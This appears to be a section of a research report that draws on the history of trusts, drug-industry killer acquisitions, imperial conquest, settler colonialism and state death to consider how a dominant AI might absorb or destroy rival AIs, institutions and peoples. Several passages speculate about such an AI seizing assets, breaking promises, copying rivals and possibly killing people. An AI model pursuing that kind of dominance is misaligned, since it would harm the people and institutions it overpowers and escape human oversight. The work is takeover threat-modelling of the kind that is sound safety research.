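A sensible owner may sell cheaply, even though low prices can't last forever, because the owner cannot tell why prices are low. *Predation, Mergers, and Incomplete Information* (Saloner, 1987) models a firm that wants to take over its only competitor. The firm first expands its output, as a firm with low costs would. The competitor concludes that the firm may have lower costs than it thought, and accepts worse terms. The tactic can be rational even when both sides expect a takeover.

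Bolton and colleagues give a numerical example of the bluff. Two firms make a product for $50 and sell it for $60. One cuts its price to $40, and the other has to guess whether a technical breakthrough made this possible. The second firm can earn $55,000 elsewhere if it leaves the market. If it stays, it will earn $95,000 if the price cut is a bluff and lose $5,000 if the breakthrough is real. If it thinks the two are equally likely, it expects to earn $45,000 from staying, so it leaves. It should stay only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its competitor is bluffing.

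This mechanism doesn't explain the sugar purchases. Refiners knew one another's costs to within about five cents per hundred pounds. Genesove and Mullin calculate that a false belief about a difference of that size could have saved American Sugar at most $486,000 a year, while the actual saving was at least $936,000. They think it more likely that the refiners had learned something about American Sugar's intentions. American Sugar had sold at very low prices for 18 of the previous 22 months, and the refiners had no reason to believe it would stop.

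AI developers know far less about one another's systems than sugar refiners knew about one another's boilers, so bluffing about capability might work better among AI developers. But a dominant AI would hardly need to bluff, because its rivals would already know they could not win.

A reputation for ruining competitors also deters people from starting businesses in order to be bought out. A firm that always pays well for its competitors attracts new ones, and an occasional price war discourages them. Reighard's later refineries look very much like businesses built to be sold. In sugar, most of the people who started new refineries either had sold out in 1887 or were the brothers or sons of men who had. One entrepreneur, Adolph Segal, built a refinery and sold it to American Sugar before it had gone into production.

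### Rivals left in business

Some competitors survived without selling. Arbuckle Brothers, the country's dominant coffee roaster, entered sugar refining in 1898 and was still in the business when the price war ended. It had enough money of its own to outlast losses that smaller refiners could not. American Sugar had also bought a coffee-roasting firm and started a second price war in coffee, but failed to dislodge Arbuckle.

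The Cornplanter Refining Company used a different defence, the threat of retaliation. When a Standard manager threatened to drive it out of the Minnesota market around St. Paul, Cornplanter's manager replied that "if you cut the market I will cut you for 200 miles around", which would have forced Standard to sell at a loss across that area. By McGee's account, Standard did not carry out its threat. After a separate price war in Boston, the two companies agreed to divide the market, and the price rose from 6.5 to 10 cents within days. Dalton and Esposito, whose account Leslie quotes, read the Boston agreement as a surrender in which Cornplanter gave up 80 per cent of its sales there and its freedom to set prices.

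Both companies were expensive to fight, which is the cost of conflict described in the previous section. Cornplanter was also less independent than its survival suggests.

### Buying a rival to close it

The trusts usually wanted control of an existing plant, but a modern firm may buy a competitor that has not yet sold anything, to make sure it never does. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for this in the pharmaceutical industry. Their opening example is Questcor, which had an American monopoly in a class of hormone drugs used to treat infantile spasms and other conditions. In 2013 it bought the US rights to develop Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, but did not develop it.

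A buyer may stop developing a rival's product to protect its existing profits. Suppose a new drug would earn $100 million, of which $70 million would come from patients who now use the buyer's existing drug. An independent developer would gain the full $100 million, but the buyer would gain only $30 million. If development costs $50 million, the independent developer would continue and the buyer would stop. The buyer has more profit to protect when its existing drug faces less competition.

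Cunningham and colleagues followed more than 16,000 drug projects, begun by more than 4,000 companies over two and a half decades, and recorded each year whether work on them continued, even if their owner had changed. They counted an acquisition as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that targeted the same type of condition through the same biological mechanism. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4 per cent less likely to be developed further than other acquired projects. Before the acquisition, the development rates of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable.

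Several details fit the theory. The fall came mostly from projects that stopped immediately and for good. It was concentrated where the buyer faced few competing drugs and where its own patent had many years left. Companies were almost four times as likely to make an acquisition when there was an overlap. The overlapping deals clustered just below the value at which a buyer has to notify the American competition authorities, while other deals did not. Projects bought in deals below that threshold ended more often and reached the market less often.

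The researchers estimate from these patterns that 5.3 to 7.4 per cent of all acquisitions in their sample, or 46 to 63 a year, were made to end the target's project. They describe the estimate as conservative because their definition of overlap would miss a buyer that suppressed a drug that treats the same disease through a different mechanism.

The estimate is still an inference about motives from what happened afterwards, and other explanations could produce the same pattern:

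- A buyer with several new projects might keep only the best. But the result also holds for target companies that had a single drug.
- It might have bought a project that was already failing. But overlapping projects showed no decline before the purchase, and their owners did not sell for less on average.
- It might have wanted the technology for something else. But its later drugs were not chemically closer to the ones it had bought, and it did not cite their patents more often.
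- It might have wanted the scientists. But only 22 per cent of the target's inventors ever worked for the buyer, and those who did became no more productive.

These checks make innocent explanations less plausible, but they don't rule out a mixed one. A company may buy a project intending to finish it, then find that finishing is no longer profitable once it owns both drugs. The statistics would look similar, and the project would still be dropped. Cunningham and colleagues also do not conclude that such purchases harm society overall, because the prospect of selling to a large company encourages people to start new projects.

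The other 93 to 95 per cent of acquisitions may matter more for the comparison with AI. Most buyers in this industry were apparently not buying in order to destroy, even though they had the legal right to shelve whatever they bought. But the minority who were had strong market power, a lot to lose and a target whose product could directly replace their own. A dominant AI facing another AI that could replace it would be in a very similar position.

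### What the buyer keeps

Once a buyer has decided to keep a company running, it must decide how much to change. In *Managing Acquisitions* (1991), the management scholars Philippe Haspeslagh and David Jemison say this depends on how much the two organisations need to exchange skills and resources for the purchase to pay off, and on how far the acquired company's value depends on leaving it alone.

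| | Little need for autonomy | Great need for autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Little need to exchange** | Holding: the buyer owns the company and does little to integrate it | Preservation: the company keeps its own ways and people |
| **Great need to exchange** | Absorption: the buyer dissolves the boundary between the two | Symbiosis: the two stay distinct at first and gradually mix |

Their definition of "absorption" is narrower than this report's, which covers all four categories. In their terms, Unilever's agreement with Ben & Jerry's promised preservation, at least for the social mission. Standard practiced absorption in the narrow sense when it bought a refinery, moved its managers into the group and scrapped the plant.

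Autonomy is needed largely because skilled people dislike being reorganised and can leave. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), J. Daniel Kim used US census data to compare employees of acquired technology start-ups with people the same kinds of buyer had hired directly. A third of the acquired workers left within a year, against 12 per cent of the direct hires. Kim argues that the acquired workers left more often because, unlike the direct hires, they had not chosen their employer. The acquired workers who left were also more likely to start their own companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

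Standard had the same trouble. Emery sold it two refineries, then bought a small one in Bradford, Pennsylvania, for $5,000 and built it into a business worth at least fifty times as much. After Standard dismissed H. C. Boardman in 1904, he opened an oil-marketing business in Augusta, Georgia, and took a third of the local trade. Buyers responded with contracts to keep sellers from competing again. When the partners in one Pennsylvania refinery sold it in 1886, they had to agree not to go back into refining.

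Employees' freedom to leave is one of the main protections for an acquired firm's structure. An acquired AI system could not resign, so a dominant AI would have less reason to keep that system's structure intact. The human staff of an absorbed institution would have this freedom only if they had somewhere else to go.

### Takeovers among AI companies

In its 2025 deal with Windsurf, Google got the leaders and technology it most wanted without the cost of running the rest of the company. Such a deal may also escape the scrutiny that a full purchase would attract, as the drug deals just below the notification threshold did. But it was not a killer acquisition, because Google's licence was not exclusive and the product continued under another owner.

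SpaceX, by contrast, bought the whole of Cursor, which is now called Grok Build. Its reuse of Cursor's software resembles symbiosis moving toward full absorption, although a few months is too soon to judge.

The table below scores these takeovers and some of the older ones on the four things that can survive separately.

| Takeover | Members | Assets and skills | Organisation | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
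| Scofield, Shurmer & Teagle, 1901 | All but three employees stayed | Kept | Continued under another name until about 1905 | Competing with Standard ended |
| Emery's Philadelphia refinery | Emery left and competed again | Plant scrapped | Ended | Survived in Emery's next business |
| Nashville Tobacco Works, 1906 | Owners sold out | Kept | Kept, as a false independent | Replaced |
| Synacthen's US rights, 2013 | Not part of the deal | Bought and left unused | Not part of the deal | Ended in the US |
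| Windsurf, 2025 | Divided between two buyers | Licensed to one, sold to the other | Passed to Cognition without its leaders | Now Cognition's to set |
| Cursor, 2026 | Passed to SpaceX | Kept and reused | Much of it kept | Now SpaceX's to set |

The last column varies the least. Assets survived in most of these cases and people in several, but the purpose of competing with the buyer survived only where somebody left and started again. Scofield, Shurmer & Teagle lost the least by most measures, but it also stopped being a rival.

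### What firms cannot do to each other

All these transactions depended on courts. The sugar refiners who sold in 1900 accepted future dividends from the company that had just spent two years trying to ruin them. That would have been reckless if no judge could have made it pay. Agreements were fragile where the law would not help. In 1876 Standard guaranteed Scofield, Shurmer & Teagle a minimum profit if it limited its output. Four years later the smaller firm broke the contract, and when Standard tried to enforce it, the firm denounced the contract as the tool of an unlawful monopoly. Standard eventually bought the firm outright. A dominant AI could break such a promise just as easily, and its rivals could not respond by buying it, as Standard did.

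The sellers could also use their money outside Standard's control. Reighard could spend his in an economy that Standard did not run, and Emery could put his into another refinery. Payment from a dominant AI would be worth only what the AI allowed it to buy. A government also could not benefit from the proceeds of selling itself, though the individuals in it might hope to retire on them.

Competition law can restrain dominant firms, but it can also make ruining a competitor more attractive. In 1911 the courts broke up Standard Oil and American Tobacco, which persuaded American Sugar to give up control of the company it had formed from its defeated rivals. But American law may let a dominant firm buy a failing competitor when it would have blocked the purchase of a healthy one, and Bolton and colleagues point out that the authorities may never learn that the buyer caused the failure. An AI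 beyond the reach of any law would not need to weaken a rival to get a purchase approved.

A dominant AI would also avoid most of the costs that made ruin a bad bargain in McGee's analysis. It would not have to sell anything at a loss, since it could seize what it wanted. A bankrupt sugar refinery is useless for any other purpose, so it remains available for a new owner to reopen, whereas the AI could run its own software in a rival's data centre. Skilled people could keep returning to compete with Standard Oil because killing them was out of the question. McGee dismissed murder as too expensive, which is a reasonable assumption about an oil company but might not hold for a dominant AI.

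## When did empires incorporate the conquered, and when did they destroy them?

Most conquerors could kill the people they defeated, but they did so selectively. Rome razed Carthage but made allies of most of the Italian cities it had beaten. Genghis Khan ordered a massacre of the Tatars but gave the Uighurs much of his empire's clerical work. In each case the same government made both choices, so a general taste for cruelty or mercy cannot explain the difference. The choice depended mostly on what the conqueror needed and feared, though an old grudge seems to have decided the Tatars' fate.

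### Rome's allies and Rome's rival

By 264 BC Rome controlled Italy south of the Po valley. It had defeated many of the peninsula's cities in war and taken land from them, but it generally left them their own magistrates and laws. Rome needed soldiers, and under their treaties the allied cities had to supply and pay troops whenever it asked. In return they paid no tribute and received a share of the plunder. The allies usually made up half or more of a Roman army. According to the Greek historian Polybius, Rome and its allies had more than 700,000 men fit for the infantry and 70,000 for the cavalry in 225 BC.

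Rome mainly feared a coalition. After crushing a revolt by the Latin cities in 338 BC, it barred many of them from holding joint councils, trading or intermarrying with one another, so that each had to deal with Rome alone.

Hannibal of Carthage severely tested this system in 216 BC, when he destroyed a huge Roman army at Cannae and offered Rome's allies their freedom. Much of southern Italy went over to him, but most of central Italy did not. In 211 BC the Romans retook Capua, the largest city to defect. They executed its leading senators, confiscated its land and ended its existence as a political body by abolishing its senate, assembly and magistrates. The historian Livy reports that they spared the buildings so that the people who farmed the land would have somewhere to live.

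Rome gave its allies citizenship much later, and only under pressure. They wanted the vote and protection from Roman officials, but Rome refused until many of the allies rebelled in 91 BC. The next year it offered citizenship to those who had stayed loyal, and it soon extended the offer to rebels who laid down their arms. Rome had relied on allied troops for two centuries, which gave the allies far more bargaining power than they had when Rome first defeated them.

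Carthage had much less to offer Rome, which already drew grain from Sicily and Sardinia and cavalry from Carthage's neighbour, Numidia. Carthage had lost its second war with Rome in 201 BC, and the peace treaty left it with ten warships, an indemnity to pay over fifty years and a ban on waging war without Rome's permission. By the late 150s it had finished paying and was rich again. Some senators, led by Cato the Elder, feared that it would recover its military strength too.

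When the Carthaginians raised an army to resist Numidia's encroachments, they broke their treaty with Rome and gave the Romans a pretext for war. In 149 BC they surrendered unconditionally, hoping to avoid war. According to the historian Appian, the Romans demanded 300 children as hostages and then every weapon in the city, including 2,000 catapults. Once they had both, the consuls announced that they would demolish Carthage and that its people must move about ten miles inland. The Carthaginians made new weapons and held out for three years. In 146 BC the Romans burned the city and sold some 50,000 survivors into slavery.

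Each concession led to another demand, as in Fearon's model of bargaining over sources of power, until the last demand was so large that a nearly hopeless war seemed better than accepting it.

Historians argue about why Rome destroyed Carthage. Carthage had almost no navy and was hardly an immediate danger. Generals' desire for glory and soldiers' desire for plunder may have mattered as much as fear. But Rome did not set out to destroy cities because they were Phoenician. Utica, a short way up the coast, was also founded by Phoenicians. It went over to Rome before the siege began, and Rome gave it land and made it the capital of the new province. Utica had a good harbour and had never been a serious rival.

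### Claudius and the Gauls

Julius Caesar treated the peoples of Gaul, roughly modern France and Belgium, just as unevenly. In 53 BC he invited neighbouring tribes to plunder the Eburones, who had destroyed one of his legions, and wrote that he wanted their very name to disappear. After his decisive victory at Alesia the following year, he gave each of his soldiers a prisoner as a slave. But he sent some 20,000 prisoners home to the Aedui and the Arverni, two of the most powerful Gallic peoples, hoping to regain their loyalty because he could not hold Gaul without such allies.

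A century later, in AD 48, leading Gauls who already had Roman citizenship asked for the right to hold office at Rome, which would let them enter the Senate. Tacitus describes the debate in book 11 of his *Annals*. Opponents told the emperor Claudius that Italy could supply its own senators, that rich Gauls would crowd out poorer nobles from near Rome, and that the Gauls' ancestors had besieged Caesar at Alesia.

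Claudius replied that his own ancestor had been a Sabine, whom Rome had made a citizen and a nobleman at once. He argued that Sparta and Athens fell, despite their strength in war, because they kept the people they conquered at a distance as foreigners. Rome's founder had fought several peoples and made them fellow citizens on the same day. Claudius said the Gauls had kept the peace since their defeat, adopted Roman customs and married into Roman families, and that it was better for them to "bring us their gold and their wealth rather than enjoy it in isolation". He answered the complaint that this was new by saying that every old Roman institution had once been new. The Senate agreed, and the Aedui became the first of these Gauls to gain the right to sit in it.

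Part of Claudius's actual speech survives on a bronze tablet from Lyon, which shows that Tacitus rearranged and tightened the argument considerably. Both versions rely on the Gauls' long record of loyalty. Claudius was proposing to co-opt a small class of wealthy men whom no one outside the Senate still feared. Caesar had killed or enslaved enormous numbers of their great-grandfathers' generation, and Claudius's reasoning would have done little to protect them. His argument also assumes that an empire can gain from its subjects' wealth and talent, and can gain more by sharing power with them.

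### The Tatars and the Uighurs

Temüjin, the future Genghis Khan, grew up among rival peoples on the eastern steppe. The Tatars had allied with the Jin dynasty of northern China in the 1160s and defeated the Mongols' forerunners. According to *The Secret History of the Mongols*, a thirteenth-century Mongol chronicle, some Tatars later recognised Temüjin's father at a feast, remembered that he had beaten them in battle, and poisoned his drink.

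Temüjin defeated the Tatars in 1202. According to the chronicle, he and his kinsmen decided to kill every male taller than the linchpin of a cart wheel and to share out the others as servants. The Tatars learned of this, hid knives in their sleeves and killed many Mongols before they died. A few individuals did well afterwards. Temüjin married two Tatar sisters, and Shigi Qutuqu, a Tatar foundling whom his family had raised, became the empire's chief judge. But the Tatars no longer existed as a group that could fight or make alliances.

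Temüjin had reason to fear another alliance between the Tatars and the Jin. He had little need for Tatar men, because his own men could already ride, herd and shoot. The same was true of the Kereit, a larger steppe people he defeated a year later, yet he distributed them among his followers without a comparable massacre. Fear and usefulness therefore do not fully explain what happened to the Tatars. Revenge, the explanation the chronicle gives, was probably part of the reason.

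The Uighurs ruled a string of wealthy oasis towns in what is now Xinjiang and paid tribute to an empire further west. In 1209 their ruler, Barchuq, killed that empire's representative and offered his allegiance to Genghis Khan. The Mongols badly needed people who could keep records, because they had only recently begun to write their own language. They had learned from Tata-Tongga, a Uighur scribe they had captured from another steppe people and set to teaching the khan's sons and nephews. Barchuq's family kept its privileges until Mongol rule in China ended.

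Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Chinese Turkestan* describes the Uighurs as the first people of advanced culture to submit voluntarily to the Mongols, who adopted their script and made them an important part of the administration. Their ruler, Barchuq, kept his throne and married one of Genghis Khan's daughters, Al-Altan. The khan had little to fear from him because the Uighurs were not a great military power and Barchuq had made an enemy of his old overlord by killing the overlord's representative.

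The bargain weakened after Genghis Khan died in 1227. His successor's government probably began to take over Uighur land and taxes, and Al-Altan seems to have gone to court to protect her husband's people. The Mongols executed her in 1246. By then the Uighurs were still useful but easier to replace, because the Mongols had other administrators to choose from. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, a merchant from Khwarazm, an empire the Mongols had devastated a few years earlier, became chief minister for all the settled lands of Central and Inner Asia. His son later governed a region that included the Uighur country.

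Mongol commanders usually gave a city a chance to surrender. If it resisted, they might kill most of its people, though they often spared craftsmen and sent them to work elsewhere. The killings helped persuade other cities to surrender.

The Mongols also considered emptying northern China. Around 1230, some courtiers told the new khan, Ögedei, that the Chinese were of no use to him and that he should turn the region into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser who had served the defeated Jin, answered that its people could pay 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain. Ögedei let him try, and was delighted when the taxes arrived. The story comes from biographers who had every reason to flatter Yelü Chucai, but the calculation is plausible, since the Mongols knew how to use grassland and had to be shown that farmers were worth more.

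### When the conqueror wants only the land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe built a general theory about conquerors who have no use for the people they conquer. *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (Wolfe, 2006) distinguishes colonies whose rulers lived off native labour from those whose settlers wanted the land for themselves. In the second kind, the people already living there were in the way, and Wolfe called the result a "logic of elimination". In an interview for The Pinky Show's *What is Settler Colonialism*, he said that slave owners go to some trouble to keep their slaves alive because they want their work, whereas settlers value indigenous people only for the land they can take from them.

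Wolfe used "elimination" more broadly than genocide. It could include expelling people, dividing communal land into private plots, or removing children and raising them as members of the settler society. Such policies often leave individuals alive but dissolve their society. He used the theory to explain why American racial rules treated black and Indian ancestry differently. A single black ancestor could make a person black, which enlarged the enslaved workforce, but a person needed a minimum share of Indian ancestry to count as Indian, which reduced the number of people with claims to land.

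Tasmania fits the theory closely. Several thousand Aboriginal people lived there when Britain began to settle it in 1803. The colonists wanted pasture for sheep, and convicts from Britain did much of the work. Killing on both sides spread along with the flocks. In 1830 the governor sent more than 2,000 men in a line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. They caught almost nobody, but over the next few years a government agent persuaded about 200 survivors to leave for a smaller island. Only 47 were still alive in 1847. Many of today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend from women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands. The hunters had abducted or bartered for many of these women, and relied on their skill at catching seals. Even in Tasmania, then, people whose labour somebody wanted had a better chance of leaving descendants.

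The cattle country of northern Australia is harder to fit into the theory. Settlers took the land there too, often violently, but few white workers would come for what the cattle stations could pay. For generations, Aboriginal stockmen did much of the work, commonly for rations and very low wages, and their families lived on the stations, many on their own ancestral land. In 1966 an industrial tribunal ruled that Aboriginal stockmen must receive equal wages from December 1968, and many stations then dismissed them and evicted their families. Historians disagree about how far the ruling caused this, since fences, trucks and helicopters were already reducing the need for stockmen.

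Wolfe knew that settlers sometimes used native labour. *Reflections on the Anthropology of Sovereignty and Settler Colonialism*, which summarises his work, treats this labour as secondary to the main aim of acquiring land. But in the north, it determined whether native people were evicted or stayed for decades, so it seems too important to be secondary. The theory is more useful when based on the demand for labour at a given time rather than the type of colony.

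One weakness of Wolfe's own version is that "elimination" covers massacre, expulsion and the grant of citizenship, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Another is that it describes settlers' aims rather than their results. *A Structure, Not an Event*, a sympathetic essay on Wolfe, stresses that indigenous peoples "exist, resist, and persist". Most of them have survived two centuries of pressure from much larger populations.

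### Who stands behind the group

A group's usefulness may matter less than its friends. Harris Mylonas, a political scientist, has studied how modern states treat groups that do not share the nationality of the majority. He argues that a state looks mainly at which foreign power supports the group, and at whether the state itself wants to change its borders or keep them. A state can assimilate a group by making its members adopt the majority's identity, exclude it by expulsion or killing, or accommodate it. In Mylonas's usage, an accommodated group has recognised minority rights inside the state and is not independent. He makes four predictions:

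| Who backs the group abroad | What the state wants | Likely policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Either | Assimilation |
| An ally | Either | Accommodation |
| An enemy | To keep its borders | Assimilation, with settlers from the majority moving in |
| An enemy | To change its borders | Exclusion |

Time and risk probably explain the difference between the last two rows. Assimilation takes a generation or more, and a government that hopes to change its borders expects a conflict sooner than that. A government content with its borders has more time, and more to lose from the crisis a mass expulsion might set off.

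In *Cross-National Variation*, a chapter of his book on nation-building, Mylonas (2013) tested these predictions on the Balkan states after the First World War and found strong support for them. Neither a group's size nor having a national homeland elsewhere made a significant difference. Groups that differed from the majority in language and religion were more likely to receive minority rights than to face assimilation, but these differences did not predict whether a state would assimilate or expel a group. Once he took foreign backing and border aims into account, Christian states were not especially likely to exclude the Muslims who had dominated the region under the Ottoman Empire. This may be the most surprising result, because revenge seems an obvious motive.

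The predictions in *The Politics of Nation-Building* were wrong in 19 per cent of the Balkan cases, according to a review of the book in E-International Relations. In some of these cases, an ally was too weak to protect the group it backed, or a government granted a group rights temporarily and meant to assimilate it later.

Changes over time are stronger evidence, because a group's language and religion stay much the same while its foreign backers change. Mylonas found that Serbia's policy towards Albanians moved from exclusion between 1878 and 1915 to assimilation after 1918, then briefly to accommodation around 1924, and back to assimilation from 1925. He attributes these shifts to relations between Serbia and Albania and to the perceived danger of a foreign-backed secession. His predictions also matched Greece's policies towards the many minorities in Macedonia, where Greece gave up its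 ambition to expand between 1916 and 1920.

It is unclear what Mylonas's theory predicts for a group that has a friendly outside backer and a hostile one at the same time. E-International Relations points out that, for Tibetans in China, he lists friendly or neutral India as the backer until 1958 and the hostile United States from 1959, as if one had replaced the other.

No outside power could back a group against a dominant AI, as in the first row of the table. Mylonas's theory would then predict assimilation, in which the group's members survive but its separate identity does not. But Mylonas confined his theory to states that want a homogeneous population, and an AI might not care whether its subjects resembled one another. His results may be more relevant to the period before any AI dominates. If a government or company relied on one AI for protection, that AI's strongest competitor could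 see the government or company as backed by an enemy.

### How states have died since 1816

Tanisha Fazal has compiled the best-known record of what happens to states. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist, according to the publisher's summary of *State Death* (Fazal, 2008). *The Return of Conquest* (Fazal, 2022) reports that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in total. Roughly a quarter of the states in that period died violently. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back. If both fractions are roughly right, about one state in eight died violently and did not come back.

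*State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival. Location mattered more. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would seize the buffer first and neither could credibly promise to leave it alone. Austria, Prussia and Russia were under much the same pressure when they divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. This is the same commitment problem, except that the victim is a third party that may have threatened nobody.

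Fazal's list, like other standard lists of states, leaves out many outside Europe and the Americas, where colonial empires conquered states in large numbers. *States and their international relations since 1816* by Butcher and Griffiths (2020) describes a wider register of 482 states, up from 363 in its first version. *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816-2011*, which introduced that first version, counts 134 states in 1816. The number fell steeply in the middle of the nineteenth century through conquest, unification and states joining others, and reached its lowest point in 1912. Some of these states were short-lived, such as Dagestan (1834 to 1859). Asian Review of Books' *Before Colonization* notes that many others, including Korea, Cambodia and Fiji, returned when colonial rule ended.

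A conquered state can come back because conquerors have usually ended the government but kept the population, who remembered being independent. Fazal finds that nationalist resistance is an important predictor of a state's return. But conquerors know this too, and she warns that those who mean to annex a territory often attack civilians indiscriminately to subdue it, or even to empty it.

Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Strong states still overthrew weaker governments, but they rarely took the territory. The Soviet Union installed a friendlier regime in Hungary in 1956 without moving the border, and Vietnam did much the same in Cambodia in 1978. Fazal attributes the decline mostly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and was strong enough to enforce. She adds that nuclear weapons made major wars more dangerous, and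 that trade gave countries access to one another's resources without fighting. In *Conquests Are Back* (Fazal, 2025), she argues that the norm is now crumbling, with Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as a leading example.

None of these restraints would obviously bind a dominant AI, and its subjects could not count on being restored later. Conquered states that regained independence usually did so because their conqueror lost a later war, went bankrupt or gave up its empire, which would not happen under a singleton that never fell.

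### The conquistadors

Rome and the Mongols had large armies, but in the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, very small forces took on enormous populations. Kokotajlo argues that technology alone cannot explain these conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his weapons, trained them and gone home. He thinks the conquistadors were also unusually good at strategy and diplomacy, mostly because they had done this sort of thing before.

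Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. The Aztecs received him warily in their capital, where he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him for months. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor Atahualpa at a supposedly peaceful meeting, and gave orders through him. After killing Atahualpa, he allied with some of the Inca generals, and the Spanish governed through a puppet Inca ruler, Manco. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had taken a chain of strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, also with local allies.

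The Spanish kept the existing hierarchies because they had no substitute. A few hundred men could not collect taxes from millions of people, but they could hold captive the man those people already obeyed. The rulers' survival was precarious, and both captive emperors were dead within about a year. Moctezuma died once the city had stopped obeying him. Kokotajlo writes that the Spanish killed him, while the Spanish maintained that he died from stones thrown by his own people. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. As more settlers arrived, the Spanish needed native rulers less, and by 1572 they had full control of Peru.

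The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did and killed their emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Critics add that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine against malaria, although they had long held a technological lead there. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor, that it also struck Cortés's native allies, and that it played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argues that even if disease had cut native strength by nine-tenths, the Spanish would still have been hopelessly outnumbered. The critics answer that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, and is then much weaker than its remaining numbers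 suggest. Kokotajlo has since accepted that disorder helped the conquerors, but maintains that such disorder is common in history.

Luck is harder to rule out. Kokotajlo thinks three such victories from one small region within a generation are too many to be chance. But the three are not fully independent, since Pizarro probably learned from Cortés. Afonso's case also differs in kind, because he captured ports rather than empires and his ships were better than any others in the region. The three cases are good evidence that small forces can win by recruiting allies, but much weaker evidence of how often they would.

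Disease mattered even more after the conquest. The Spanish wanted to absorb the native people as workers for their mines and estates, and the crown passed laws to protect them. The population of Mexico still fell by perhaps 80 or 90 per cent over the next century, through epidemics that overwork and hunger made worse. In some places the colonists imported enslaved Africans to replace the workers who had died.

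### What empires were short of

In almost every case described here, conquerors incorporated people who could supply something the conquerors lacked. Rome needed more soldiers than it had citizens, Genghis Khan needed clerks, and Pizarro needed somebody whom the Incas would obey. Empires often governed through local rulers because they had too few officials of their own. An AI that could run copies of itself wherever it had chips would have as many loyal officials as its hardware allowed. It might still be short of robots, factories or electricity for a while, and people who could supply those would have something to bargain with. Their position, like the Uighurs', could be secure at first and weaken as alternatives appeared.

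Conquerors also usually could not copy what the conquered knew. The Mongols could use Tata-Tongga's skill only if he was alive and willing to teach, and his pupils needed years to learn it. Written knowledge was an exception. By Pliny the Elder's account, after the fall of Carthage the Roman Senate gave away the city's libraries but ordered a Latin translation of a 28-book farming treatise by a Carthaginian named Mago. Rome could keep that knowledge without keeping any Carthaginians. Little ancient know-how was written down, but people have since recorded much of what they know, and a conqueror could copy a rival AI whole.

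An AI that could easily monitor everyone would have less reason to kill out of fear. Rome feared its allies because it could not watch them all, and much of the violence in these cases was a crude substitute for knowing who was about to rebel. But the AI would also have less reason to be generous. The Mongols used both terror and clemency partly to persuade other cities to surrender, and a dominant AI would eventually have nobody left to persuade.

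## What did incorporated peoples keep of their laws and beliefs?

A conqueror who incorporated a people instead of destroying it still had to decide how much of its society to leave in place. Many practised *indirect rule*, governing a people through its own rulers and laws. Such a society can look almost untouched from outside, because an institution can keep its form, such as a throne, court or title, after losing its function, which is the power to decide things like who pays tax or who goes to prison. The Roman Senate, for example, kept meeting for centuries after the emperors had taken over its most important decisions.

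### Ruling through whoever already rules

*An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011), by the political scientist John Gerring and three co-authors, argues that the choice between direct and indirect rule depends largely on how much government the weaker side already has. A conqueror who finds a working hierarchy of officials, courts and tax collectors can give orders to the person at the top. Where no such hierarchy exists, nobody commands obedience over a wide area, so the conqueror has to build an administration. Strong institutions should therefore survive conquest more often than weak ones.

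Organisation makes a people both useful and threatening to a conqueror, and it probably protects them only once the conqueror no longer fears them. This may explain Rome's treatment of Carthage and of the Latin cities, whose joint councils it banned because organised neighbours were dangerous.

For Britain's colonies, Gerring and his co-authors relied heavily on figures from the sociologist Matthew Lange, who measured indirect rule by the share of court cases that customary courts heard in 1955. Hariri's *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, which covers 111 countries outside Europe, similarly finds that older states were harder to colonise. When Europeans did colonise them, they were more likely to rule indirectly and less likely to settle. These countries were also more likely to stay autocratic, so indirect rule often preserved the power of kings over their subjects.

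Müller-Crepon (2020), in *Continuity or Change?*, tested the theory in eight British colonies in Africa. Britain used less administrative effort, and gave local authorities more power, where a centralised state had existed before. The French colonies show no such pattern. French rule ended the ruling lines of seven in ten precolonial states, twice the British proportion. Müller-Crepon attributes the difference to France's centralised model of administration, its republican ideology and its larger supply of officials. The theory fits the British colonies but not the French ones, which suggests that the conqueror's own resources and beliefs matter as much as the institutions already in place.

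Some of the "traditional" institutions that colonial officials worked through were also new. The African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*, a shorter account of the same research, describes the "warrant chiefs" of south-eastern Nigeria. Britain found no central rulers there, so it appointed chiefs, whose power came mainly from colonial decree.

*Indirect Rule and Varieties of Governance* (Naseemullah and Staniland, 2016) objects that Gerring and his co-authors used one average for each colony and treated indirect rule as a single thing. An average can hide variation like that in Punjab, which Britain annexed in 1849 and ruled in three ways under one chief commissioner. British officials governed some farming districts directly. In others the same laws applied on paper, but local strongmen with private police and jails enforced their own. In the tribal areas Britain shared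 power with local leaders under special laws and kept its own militias. The strongmen had the function of government without its form, the reverse of the Roman Senate.

### The princely states of India

India's princely states were the largest example of indirect rule. In 1910 Britain recognised about 680 of them, and they made up 45 per cent of India's territory and 23 per cent of its population. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) traces how Britain's policy towards them changed.

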